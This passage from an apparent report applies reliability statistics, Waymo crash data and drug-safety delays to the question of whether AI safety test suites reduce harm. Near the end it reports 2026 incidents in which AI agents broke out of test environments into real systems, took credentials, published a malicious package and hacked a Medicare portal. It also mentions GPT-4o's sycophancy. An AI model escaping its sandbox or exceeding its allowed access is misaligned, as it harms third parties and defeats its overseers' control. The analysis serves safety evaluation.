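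They then compared 33,798 individual files and again found a correlation close to zero (−0.02) between coverage and bugs. But these files had only 841 bugs among them, so at least 97% had none. With so many ties, the correlation could not have been much stronger than −0.3, even if every file with a bug had lower coverage than every file without one. The totals do suggest a relationship, since files with less than 30% coverage had 27 bugs per 100,000 lines, while those with at least 80% had 14.

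Part of that difference may come from the kind of code in each group. The researchers therefore held constant each file's complexity, how often it had changed and how many other parts of the program it used. Each additional unit of branch coverage was then associated with 0.3% fewer bugs, which they call a very small effect. If a unit is one percentage point, going from no coverage to full coverage would correspond to about 26% fewer bugs. But their analysis did not account for how many people used each project, and projects with more users get more bug reports.

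An earlier study by Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong covered Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system made by Avaya. Kochhar and colleagues say that files with higher coverage had slightly fewer defects at Avaya but more at Microsoft. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (Schulte, Fraser and Herbold, 2026) reports that the study adjusted for how many other functions the code called, how often it had changed and how many modification requests it had received. Mockus and colleagues concluded that higher coverage was associated with better quality, and they found no sign of diminishing returns. The raw and adjusted results can both be right if developers test the most error-prone code most heavily.

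Coverage may also predict failures without preventing them. Figures on Safari Books Online show how well different measures predicted which parts of Vista would fail. A model based on coverage was right in 83.8% of its failure predictions but identified only 54.4% of the parts that failed, while a model based on organisational structure identified 84.0% of them. These figures don't show whether parts with higher coverage failed more or less often.

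At SAP, Bach and colleagues compared code that the tests executed (covered code) with code they did not. If testing made no difference, the covered code should have needed a share of later bug fixes in proportion to its size. They examined 16,215 fixes from a year divided into 72 periods, and the covered code needed fewer than its share in 70 of them. They counted every undecided case as covered, which made a benefit harder to find and may partly explain why the reduction in each period was not large.

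The SAP result does not establish that testing kept defects from users. SAP's own staff and later tests found some of the bugs, so not all of them had escaped to users. Bach and colleagues also do not claim that the tests caused the difference, because code that is difficult to test, such as code that handles rare errors, may be more faulty to begin with.

Gren and Antinyan found little or no such relationship at another company. In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, they explain that the same coverage can leave different amounts of code untested. At 50% coverage, a file of 1,000 lines has 500 untested lines, while a file of 100 lines has 50. They identified files whose coverage had stayed at 0% or 100% for a year, which avoids this problem but excludes most partly tested code.

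Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* distinguishes studies of faults that developers corrected, faults that researchers planted, and failures in use. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites by drawing tests at random from the suites of five Java programs, then measured the share of planted faults that each new suite detected.

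Suites with higher coverage detected many more faults, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected always fell, usually to a low or moderate level, and to almost zero for one date and time library.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to holding size constant. Holmes also co-wrote this paper. They argue that size is not a confounder, meaning a separate cause that creates a misleading link between coverage and fault detection. Developers normally increase coverage by adding tests, so a comparison that holds the number of tests constant excludes much of what they do in practice. Holding size constant is the right way to find out whether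 coverage is a good basis for choosing 100 tests, but not whether adding another 100 would help.

Nobody has settled how much test coverage reduces defects in use. Schulte and colleagues say that earlier studies establish only correlations, and they have published a plan to estimate the causal effect in 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They have no results yet, but they expect higher coverage to make changes less likely to introduce bugs, with smaller gains where coverage is already high. Until there is better evidence, a developer should not assume that doubling the number of situations a suite tests will halve the number of defects that reach users.

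### From defects to failure rates in AI models

An ordinary software fault usually stays in the code until someone removes it, and the same input under the same conditions usually triggers it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a safe reply 999 times and a dangerous one the next. A developer may be able to make the dangerous reply less likely without eliminating it.

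The defect detection percentage counts a defect as either found or escaped, so it can't represent a partial repair. Suppose a suite reveals a behaviour that would cause severe harm once in 2 million conversations, and retraining reduces it to once in 20 million. Over 50 million conversations, the expected number of failures falls from 25 to 2.5, a 90% reduction in harm. The percentage would leave out the remaining failures if the behaviour were counted as found, and the improvement if it were counted as an escape.

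The number of defects also depends on how evaluators divide up behaviour. GPT-4o's sycophancy could count as one escaped defect, or as four if evaluators count flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions separately. If testing had found 90 other defects, the defect detection percentage would be 98.9% with one escape and 95.7% with four, although the model and its effects on users are the same.

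For AI models, the main outcome metric should therefore be the share of conversations with a confirmed failure, calculated separately for each severity band. In the running example, the rate of S is 0.05 per million conversations, and the new suite would have to reduce it to 0.025. A conversation with several bad replies counts once, in the band of its most serious failure. Multiple reports about the same conversation also count once, but the same dangerous advice given to ten people counts as ten failures.

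The rate of escaped defects should include failures that the developer knew about and accepted, such as when tests show that a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations and the developer releases it anyway. The evaluator should label these failures as known, so that others can distinguish them from dangers the suite missed.

For language models, the closest equivalent to code coverage is the share of topics, kinds of user and types of harm that the suite tests. As with code, a test may reach the right area without revealing the problem. If a prompt produces a dangerous reply once in 1,000 attempts, running it once will miss the problem 99.9% of the time, and running it 100 times will still miss it about 90% of the time. A developer should therefore record how many times the suite runs each prompt as well as how many situations it covers.

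## How much use must be observed before a difference shows

A failure rate measured over too little use mostly reflects chance, however carefully the evaluator counts. To work out how much use is enough, we assume for now that the developer learns of every failure immediately and that conversations fail independently. Both assumptions make measurement look easier than it is.

### A record without failures

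Suppose each conversation has the same small probability p of failing. The probability that n conversations all pass is (1 − p)^n. A clean record becomes less likely as p rises, and at some value of p it has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

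Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that software with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, but that probability would also depend on what one believed before testing.

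In the running example, a release with 50 million clean conversations puts the upper bound for severe failure S at about 1 in 17 million. The old rate was 1 in 20 million, which is below that bound, so a clean release cannot rule out an unchanged rate. Showing that S is no more frequent than 1 in 40 million, the rate promised for the new suite, takes 120 million clean conversations, or 2.4 releases.

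A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 40 million conversations has only a 5% chance of completing those 120 million without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 540 million, 13 times lower than the claimed rate. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the developer needs 190 million conversations instead of 120 million.

For catastrophic failure C, showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 billion takes 30 billion conversations without that failure. Collecting them would take 92 years. The developer would replace the model 600 times in that period, so the result would describe an average over old models rather than the model in use.

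### Comparing two suites

To find out whether the new suite has halved S, the developer has to compare two uncertain rates. Suppose half of all use takes place with the old suite and half with the new one. If the new suite makes no difference, each failure is equally likely to occur under either suite. If it halves the rate, about a third of the failures will occur under the new suite. The developer therefore needs enough failures to tell a share of one half from a share of one third.

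By convention, a test should mistake chance for a real difference in either direction no more than 5% of the time, and should detect a real halving 80% of the time (*80% power*). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of failures needed is

[(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) / (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 68.

One release with each suite produces 3.75 S failures on average (2.5 + 1.25). Collecting 68 takes about 18 releases with each, or 36 in all, which is five and a half years. The wait depends heavily on how well the suite works:

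| True reduction in S | Failures needed | Releases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 7 | 1 year |
| 50% | 68 | 36 | 5.5 years |
| 22% | 510 | 230 | 35 years |

The 22% comes from the earlier backtest example. A suite like that could spare many people from harm, but the developer would still have no statistical proof for a generation. For C, detecting even a halving would take about 18,000 releases, or 2,800 years.

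Good records from before the suite was introduced shorten the wait. If the developer knew the old rate of S exactly, about ten releases with the new suite, or a year and a half, would be enough. But a long history helps only if the old releases are comparable with the new ones. The developer should also decide the number of releases in advance. If it checks the figures after every release and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, a useless suite will appear to work far more than 5% of the time.

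A single release with no failures is still some evidence that the suite works. The chance of seeing no failures is 8% if the suite does nothing (2.5 failures expected) and 29% if it works as claimed (1.25 expected), so a release with no failures is 3.5 times as likely if the suite works. Seeing one should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the suite works from 50% to 78%, or from 20% to 47%.

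Each S failure halves that ratio. A release with one failure favours the claim by 1.7 to 1, and a release with two counts slightly against it. Three clean releases in a row would favour the claim by more than 40 to 1, but that happens only about 2% of the time even if the suite works as claimed. For C, a clean release provides almost no evidence, with a ratio of 1.0025.

### Why testing alone is not enough for the rarest failures

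Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

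In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 10 billion hours on average, or over a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but such systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten.

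*Reliability growth modelling*, which involves fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement, can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied it to data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

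Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a bad repair can make a system worse by an unlimited amount, so confidence in a repair has to come from another long run without failures. This concern also applies to a new language model, which is a much bigger change than a repair.

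According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but quickly in testing. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. They set this case aside because flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second.

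Language models may come closer to the exception, because a developer can run many conversations at once. If running and grading a conversation costs one cent (an invented figure), the 120 million conversations for S cost $1.2 million and the 30 billion for C cost $300 million. A large developer could afford the first sum. Some sampling methods need far fewer trials.

But simulated conversations have to resemble real ones, and a person or an automated grader has to judge every reply. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe conversation in a million, it would raise 30,000 false alarms in 30 billion conversations. At the current rate of C, those conversations would include about three real failures. Even if the grader flagged them all, reviewers would still have to find them among the false alarms.

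### Combining tests with earlier evidence

An assessor usually has information about a system beyond its test results. Similar systems may have a good record, or an analysis of the code may have ruled out certain faults. Bayesian inference combines this information with the test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then gives more weight to the rates that best predict the test results.

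Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews a basic version in which the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the rate is no higher than a required bound b.

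After n clean trials, the least favourable prior puts the whole probability θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining probability just above b, where the system fails the requirement but is as hard as possible to catch. The assessor's confidence that the rate is within the bound is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that C occurs no more than once in 10 billion conversations, and the ambitious target is once in 100 billion. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the model meets the target needs about 8.3 billion conversations without C, or 166 releases, which would take 25 years instead of the 92 required under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 33 billion conversations, slightly more than under that rule. One who starts with 95% confidence needs no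 testing.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior, and it is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence that a language model fails catastrophically less than once in 100 billion conversations. The method is more useful for S, although the assessor must still justify the 90%. Suppose the bound is 1 in 40 million and the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the model meets a target ten times stricter. The developer then needs 33 million clean conversations, fewer than one release provides, while the rule of three requires 120 million.

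The answer is also conservative only for the claim it was calculated for. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability, given the assessor's beliefs, that software will handle its next uses without failing. They note that the worst prior for this forecast may differ from the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate, so an assessor who wants both figures has to calculate them separately.

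### When failures come in clusters

A language model's failures may not be independent. If a prompt that causes S spreads on social media, hundreds of people may try it in one afternoon after months when nobody did. Salako and Zhao give the example of a driverless car that makes a series of mistakes when driving conditions suddenly change.

To allow for this, they use a model with two quantities: the overall failure rate x, and the probability λ that one failure immediately follows another. The probability of n clean trials becomes

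(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, a system that starts failing never stops, so the formula reduces to 1 − x and a million clean trials are no better evidence than one. For values of λ between x and 1, when failures are rare, n clean trials provide about as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent ones. With λ at 0.9, a clean release of 50 million conversations is equivalent to 5 million independent ones, and the upper bound on S rises from 1 in 17 million to 1 in 1.7 million.

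An assessor rarely knows λ, and even a small doubt about independence can matter. In their paper on independent tests, Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. In their work on correlated tests, they add that the assumption is sometimes harmless, and that an assessor needs a certain amount of confidence before testing starts, or else more tests without a failure will eventually lower that confidence.

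A very long run without failures can have two explanations. The system may be reliable, or its failures may come in bursts and the first has not happened yet. As the run gets longer, a reliable system with a small, steady failure rate becomes less likely to have stayed clean, but a system with extreme bursts does not. Salako and Zhao find that in some cases a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against bursts.

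Clusters also slow down the comparison of two suites. If S failures arrive four at a time but their average rate stays the same, the developer needs to observe about 68 clusters rather than 68 failures. That takes 144 releases instead of 36, and 22 years instead of five and a half.

### When a few events cause most of the harm

The developer also cares how severe the failures are, and could compare the average harm per release instead of the number of failures. Suppose each S failure hurts one person and each C failure hurts 10,000. Each release is then expected to hurt 2.5 people through S failures and 50 through C failures (10,000/200), so C failures account for 95% of the expected harm.

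Over 36 releases, however, the recorded average is unlikely to come close to the true average of 52.5 people hurt per release. There is an 84% chance that C never happens in that time, in which case the developer would record an average of about 2.5, one twenty-first of the true figure. If C happened once, the recorded average would be about 280, more than five times the true one.

If a suite halved S but left C unchanged, harm would usually appear to have halved, although expected harm had fallen by only 2.4%. A suite that halved both would look disastrous if the one C failure happened to fall in the half of the record where the suite was used.

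Statisticians call harm *heavy-tailed* when rare, very large events make up much of the total. In a common model, the probability that an event harms more than x people is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 1.5, halving the error in the average takes about eight times as many events, instead of the usual four. If α is 1 or less, the expected harm in the model is infinite, and the recorded average tends to keep growing as larger events occur. In reality, the size of the population limits how many people an event can harm, but the average still could not be determined from any feasible record.

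Besides reporting S and C separately, the evaluator should therefore give an upper bound for C even if it has never happened. After 36 releases without C, the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 600 million conversations. If each failure hurts 10,000 people, that means an average of up to 833 people hurt per release. Reporting this bound conveys the uncertainty much more honestly than reporting an average of 2.5.

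### Injuries and deaths in driverless cars

Safety figures for driverless cars are based on more exposure than those for most AI systems, and crash severity is fairly easy to classify. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The rule of three gives a simple version of this calculation. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a US death rate of 1.11 per 100 million miles in 2019, so a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

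Waymo's cars have now driven about that far. They had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, which publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Multiplying the rates by the miles gives these approximate counts:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
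| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

There are easily enough injuries to show a difference. Waymo had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. Allowing for chance variation in the count of three, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. But Waymo doesn't count a crash as causing serious injury or death until it obtains the police report, so the count may rise.

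Because the human figures come from far more miles, nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's own record. The main doubt is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo uses human crashes on similar roads, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate because 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

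The figures come from the company, but researchers elsewhere have found something similar. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. Its estimated rate for crashes of all kinds in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample there was small.

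Small samples can also mislead in Waymo's favour. Waymo shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles its cars drove 67 million miles. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over that distance, so having none is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. In Atlanta its cars drove 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes there.

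Raw crash counts can mislead here too. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it had also put many more cars on the road. More than 80% of the crashes reported so far in 2026 caused no apparent injuries.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars change the rate of deaths. The company says so and does not report deaths separately. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. Two of them happened before the end of June 2026. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles. If there were no other fatal crashes, these two are compatible with a rate anywhere from a twelfth of the human rate to more than twice it.

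Even this comparison is rough. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using it. It also counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record counts crashes involving its cars. The human rate also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports that it rose by 23% during the pandemic, to 1.37 per 100 million miles.

If driverless cars reduce deaths by about 80%, as they seem to do for injuries, roughly 650 million miles of driving should be enough to show it. If they only halve deaths, it would take more than 2 billion miles. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is unconvinced by the enthusiasm for the technology. His title is still accurate for deaths, but it seems too sceptical for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles*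 (2025) takes a middle position, treating the fall in injuries as real but as an early signal.

None of these figures isolates the effect of Waymo's testing, because they compare its cars with human drivers rather than with the same cars released under a weaker suite. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, since each version alone would have too few crashes to analyze. Showing that a new suite reduces harm takes longer when the system is already safer, because there are fewer crashes to count. If a new suite were expected to halve the present rate of injury crashes, collecting 68 of them would take about 135 million miles, split equally between cars with and without the suite. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could do that in perhaps a year. Crashes that cause serious injury or death now happen about once in 90 million miles, so the same test for them would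 take some 8 billion miles.

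## Allowing for failures that surface late

The sample sizes so far assume that a developer learns of every failure as soon as it happens. An evaluator who knows how long failures usually take to surface can correct an early count, provided the delay stays about the same from one release to the next.

### Four delays

Suppose a model is released on 1 January. On 20 January it wrongly tells a user to stop taking a medicine. The user falls ill in April, and a doctor connects the illness with the advice in June. The developer hears about the failure and counts it at the beginning of August, seven months after the release.

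Those seven months consist of four delays: from release to the first failure, from failure to harm, from harm to discovery, and from discovery to report. The first delay depends mainly on how common the failure is and how heavily people use the model. In the running example, severe failure S occurs about once every three weeks. The evaluator should not correct for this delay, because a safer model takes longer to fail. The other three delays hide failures that have already happened, so the evaluator should correct for them.

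The time from failure to harm depends on the kind of failure. A model that deletes someone's files does the damage immediately, while bad dietary advice may take months to make anyone ill. Discovery depends on someone linking the harm to the model, and reporting depends on whether and when that person tells the developer. Discovery can also come before harm, as when a monitoring system flags a dangerous reply before anyone acts on it. The evaluator should record the dates of the failure, harm, discovery and report, because a developer that knows only when reports arrived cannot tell whether people are discovering failures later or reporting them more slowly.

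### Why the newest release looks safest

Statisticians call an observation *censored* when it stops before the event of interest has had time to appear. An eight-week-old release with no reported failures may have had none, or several that nobody has discovered yet.

Censoring can create an improvement out of nothing. Suppose five successive releases each have 25 escapes of all severities, and the developer counts them all on the same day:

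| Age of release | Share of escapes usually known by then | Escapes known today |
|---|---|---|
| 40 weeks | Nearly all | 25 |
| 32 weeks | 92% | 23 |
| 24 weeks | 80% | 20 |
| 16 weeks | 60% | 15 |
| 8 weeks | 40% | 10 |

The known escapes fall by 60% from the oldest release to the newest, although every release is equally bad. If the developer had introduced a new test suite with the newest release, the suite would appear to have caused the fall. The defect detection percentage has the same problem. If testing had found 90 defects in the newest release, the percentage would start at 90% and fall to 78% as the remaining escapes were found.

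Drug safety researchers face this problem too. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* examines when antibody drugs acquired new boxed warnings, the most serious kind the US medicines regulator, the FDA, puts on a label. Drugs that had been on the market longer had more of them, so the study also gives a rate of 3.4% per year on the market, based on 19 new warnings over 562 years for all the drugs combined. Dividing by time makes old and new drugs easier to compare, but it works well only if a drug is about as likely to acquire a warning in its first year as in its tenth.

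### Correcting the count

The evaluator first sets a follow-up window long enough for nearly all escapes to surface, say 40 weeks, and applies it to every release. The simplest fair comparison uses only releases that have completed the window. Medical researchers often do this. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, for example, leaves out drugs approved after 2012 because researchers had not had enough time to complete and publish later trials of them. A developer that follows this rule has to wait 40 weeks for a result, and by then it has released five more models.

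Comparing releases at the same age gives an earlier answer. Suppose an old release has 25 known escapes after 40 weeks, and a new one, the first to go through the new suite, has 12 after eight weeks. When the old release was eight weeks old, the developer knew of only ten of its escapes. The new release therefore has two more known escapes at the same age, although the current totals make it look as if escapes have halved.

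To estimate the final total, the evaluator needs to know what share of escapes usually surfaces by each age. Suppose three old releases had 24, 25 and 26 escapes after 40 weeks, or 75 in all, and the developer knew of 30 of them by week eight. The share at eight weeks is 30/75, or 40%. The estimate for the new release is then

escapes known so far / share usually known at that age = 12 / 0.4 = 30.

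The best estimate is therefore that the new release had 30 escapes, which is worse than the old release's 25. This estimate is rough, because chance variation in the count of 12 alone makes any total between about 16 and 52 plausible, and the 40% is uncertain too. If the true share were 50%, the estimate would be 24, slightly better than the old release. The developer can conclude that the apparent halving is an illusion, but not yet that the suite has made things worse.

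Insurers have the same problem with claims that arrive years after an accident, and they often use a version of this calculation called the *chain ladder*. The evaluator works out how much counts usually grow from each age to the next. In the table of five releases, counts grow by a factor of 1.5 between weeks 8 and 16 (15/10), then by 1.33, 1.15 and 1.09. Multiplying the four factors gives 2.5, and 12 × 2.5 is again 30. This method can also use releases that haven't completed the window, since a release only 16 weeks old helps to estimate the first factor. If that factor falls from 1.5 to 1.2 over several releases, the developer has an early sign that the pattern of delay is changing.

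Scaling up the count doesn't work when it is zero, since zero divided by 0.4 is still zero. Zero counts will be common for S. If the developer usually knows of 40% of S failures by week eight, then at the old rate it will know of one per release on average, and about 37% of releases will have no known S failures. The evaluator can scale down the exposure instead. A release with 50 million conversations and 40% of its failures known provides about as much evidence as 20 million conversations with every failure known. By the rule of three, a clean record then puts the upper bound for S at 1 in 6.7 million conversations instead of 1 in 17 million. A clean record also favours the claim that the suite has halved S by only 1.6 to 1, compared with 3.5 to 1 when the developer learns of every failure immediately.

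The 40% must be estimated from S failures, not all escapes, because a severe failure may surface faster if it makes the news, or more slowly if the victim's lawyers advise silence. With so few S failures, the evaluator should try several plausible shares and report how much the answer changes. Even then, correcting for delay can't account for failures that are never reported.

### How long a window is long enough

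Research on medicines gives an idea of how long safety problems can take to surface. The FDA's accelerated approval lets promising drugs reach patients on earlier evidence than usual. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding a warning to the label, and two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. For those 36, the median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years. For about three-quarters of them, it was at least 1.3 years, so a 40-week window would have missed most of these first actions.

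Censoring probably makes even this median too short. A drug approved in 2020 could count toward it only if the FDA acted on the drug before the researchers stopped collecting data, so the newest drugs could contribute only short delays.

Older drugs have had more time for problems to emerge. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites a study in which half of all new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. It also reports that about a third of the new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 needed significant safety action after approval. The review covers treatments from research published between 1990 and 2010, so that each would have had at least 15 years for problems to appear.

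A developer of language models should not simply copy these periods. They include the time the FDA took to decide, and they are long partly because some of the drugs have few users (45 of the 52 cancer drugs were for rare diseases). A widely used language model reaches millions of people in a week, so its failures should start sooner. But heavy use does not speed up an illness that takes months to develop, or help a doctor realise that a chatbot's advice caused it. 40 weeks may well be too short for such harms.

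A serious flaw can go unnoticed in ordinary software for years, even when millions of people depend on it. Heartbleed, a flaw that allowed attackers to read private data from the memory of web servers, reached users in March 2012 with a new version of the OpenSSL encryption library and became public in April 2014. An evaluator who stopped counting that version's defects after 40 weeks would have missed one of the worst.

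### When the delay itself changes

The correction assumes that failures in a new release surface as quickly as they did in earlier ones. If they don't, it can turn an improvement into a deterioration or the reverse. In each row below, the evaluator assumes that the developer knows of 40% of escapes after eight weeks, as before:

| What changed | True escapes | Known after 8 weeks | Estimated total |
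|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Fewer escapes, and better monitoring finds 80% of them in 8 weeks | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Slower reporting, so only 20% surface in 8 weeks | 25 | 5 | 12.5 |
| The suite removes five escapes that would have surfaced early | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |

With better monitoring, the release has 40% fewer escapes than the old one, yet its estimate is 20% higher. The developer would see the same 12 escapes after eight weeks as in the worked example and wrongly conclude that the release was worse. Slower reporting instead makes a suite that does nothing seem to halve the number of escapes.

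The last row is the hardest case when evaluating a safety test suite, because the suite itself changes the typical delay before failures surface. Tests may be best at catching obvious failures, which users would also have noticed quickly. Removing five of these cuts the true total by 20%, from 25 to 20, but halves the count at week eight. The evaluator would report a 50% reduction and discover the mistake only as the slower failures came in. Good early results for a new suite should therefore be treated with particular suspicion.

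A developer can guard against changes in reporting by searching for failures itself on a fixed schedule. It might have the same reviewers read the same number of randomly chosen conversations from each release, always eight weeks after they took place. The sample would contain too few S failures to measure how often they occur, but it would show whether the developer was hearing about other, more common failures sooner than before.

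New search tools complicate the counts for releases whose windows closed long ago. Suppose the developer runs an AI model over the code and records of its old releases and finds five more escapes in each. The average per release rises from 25 to 30, and the share known by week eight falls from 40% to 33%. The estimate for the new release, with its 12 known escapes, then rises from 30 to 36. But if the developer now runs the same tool on every new release in its first week, the old delays no longer apply and 36 is far too high. The safest approach is to record how each escape was found and to compare releases using only the discovery methods available for all of them.

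### When models are replaced early

In the running example, each model leaves service after eight weeks, long before a 40-week window closes. Failures from its conversations can still surface after that, but it can't produce new ones. If earlier models stayed in service for 16 weeks, they had twice as long to fail, so comparing them with the newer models at 40 weeks would be unfair.

The remedy is to measure time from each conversation instead of from the model's release, follow every conversation for the same length of time, and divide the number of failures by the number of conversations. It may still be hard to tell which model failed, since someone who falls ill in week 20 may have asked three successive models for advice.

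A dangerous model can look safe if it is replaced early. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after completing the rollout, which left little time for failures missed in testing to appear. Counting failures per conversation adjusts for the shorter use, but it cannot reveal harms that take weeks of use to develop, such as a user's dependence on a model that always agrees. If the next model has the same fault, the harm will be counted against that model instead.

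### Intrusions that nobody noticed

Two cases from 2026 show how long a failure can go unnoticed even when the developer's own records contain the evidence. Both involved AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Because the failures arose during the companies' own testing and not in released products, they are not escapes and provide no failure rate for any product, but their dates can be used to measure the delay.

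On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 past test runs. In the tests, Claude was asked to break into a fictional network and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

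In six of the runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Four of these runs affected the same organisation, where Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The earliest intrusions dated from April, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the day after the review began. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

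On 22 July, Anthropic would have put the number of such intrusions at zero. The runs it later reviewed contained at least six, or one in 23,500. The evidence had been in the transcripts for up to 16 weeks and took a day to find once somebody looked. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The other case involved a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying this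 happened "during an internal evaluation". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

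| Step | Anthropic's test runs | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Earliest in April | 19 June |
| Developer discovers it | By 24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer notifies those affected | 27 July | 10 September |
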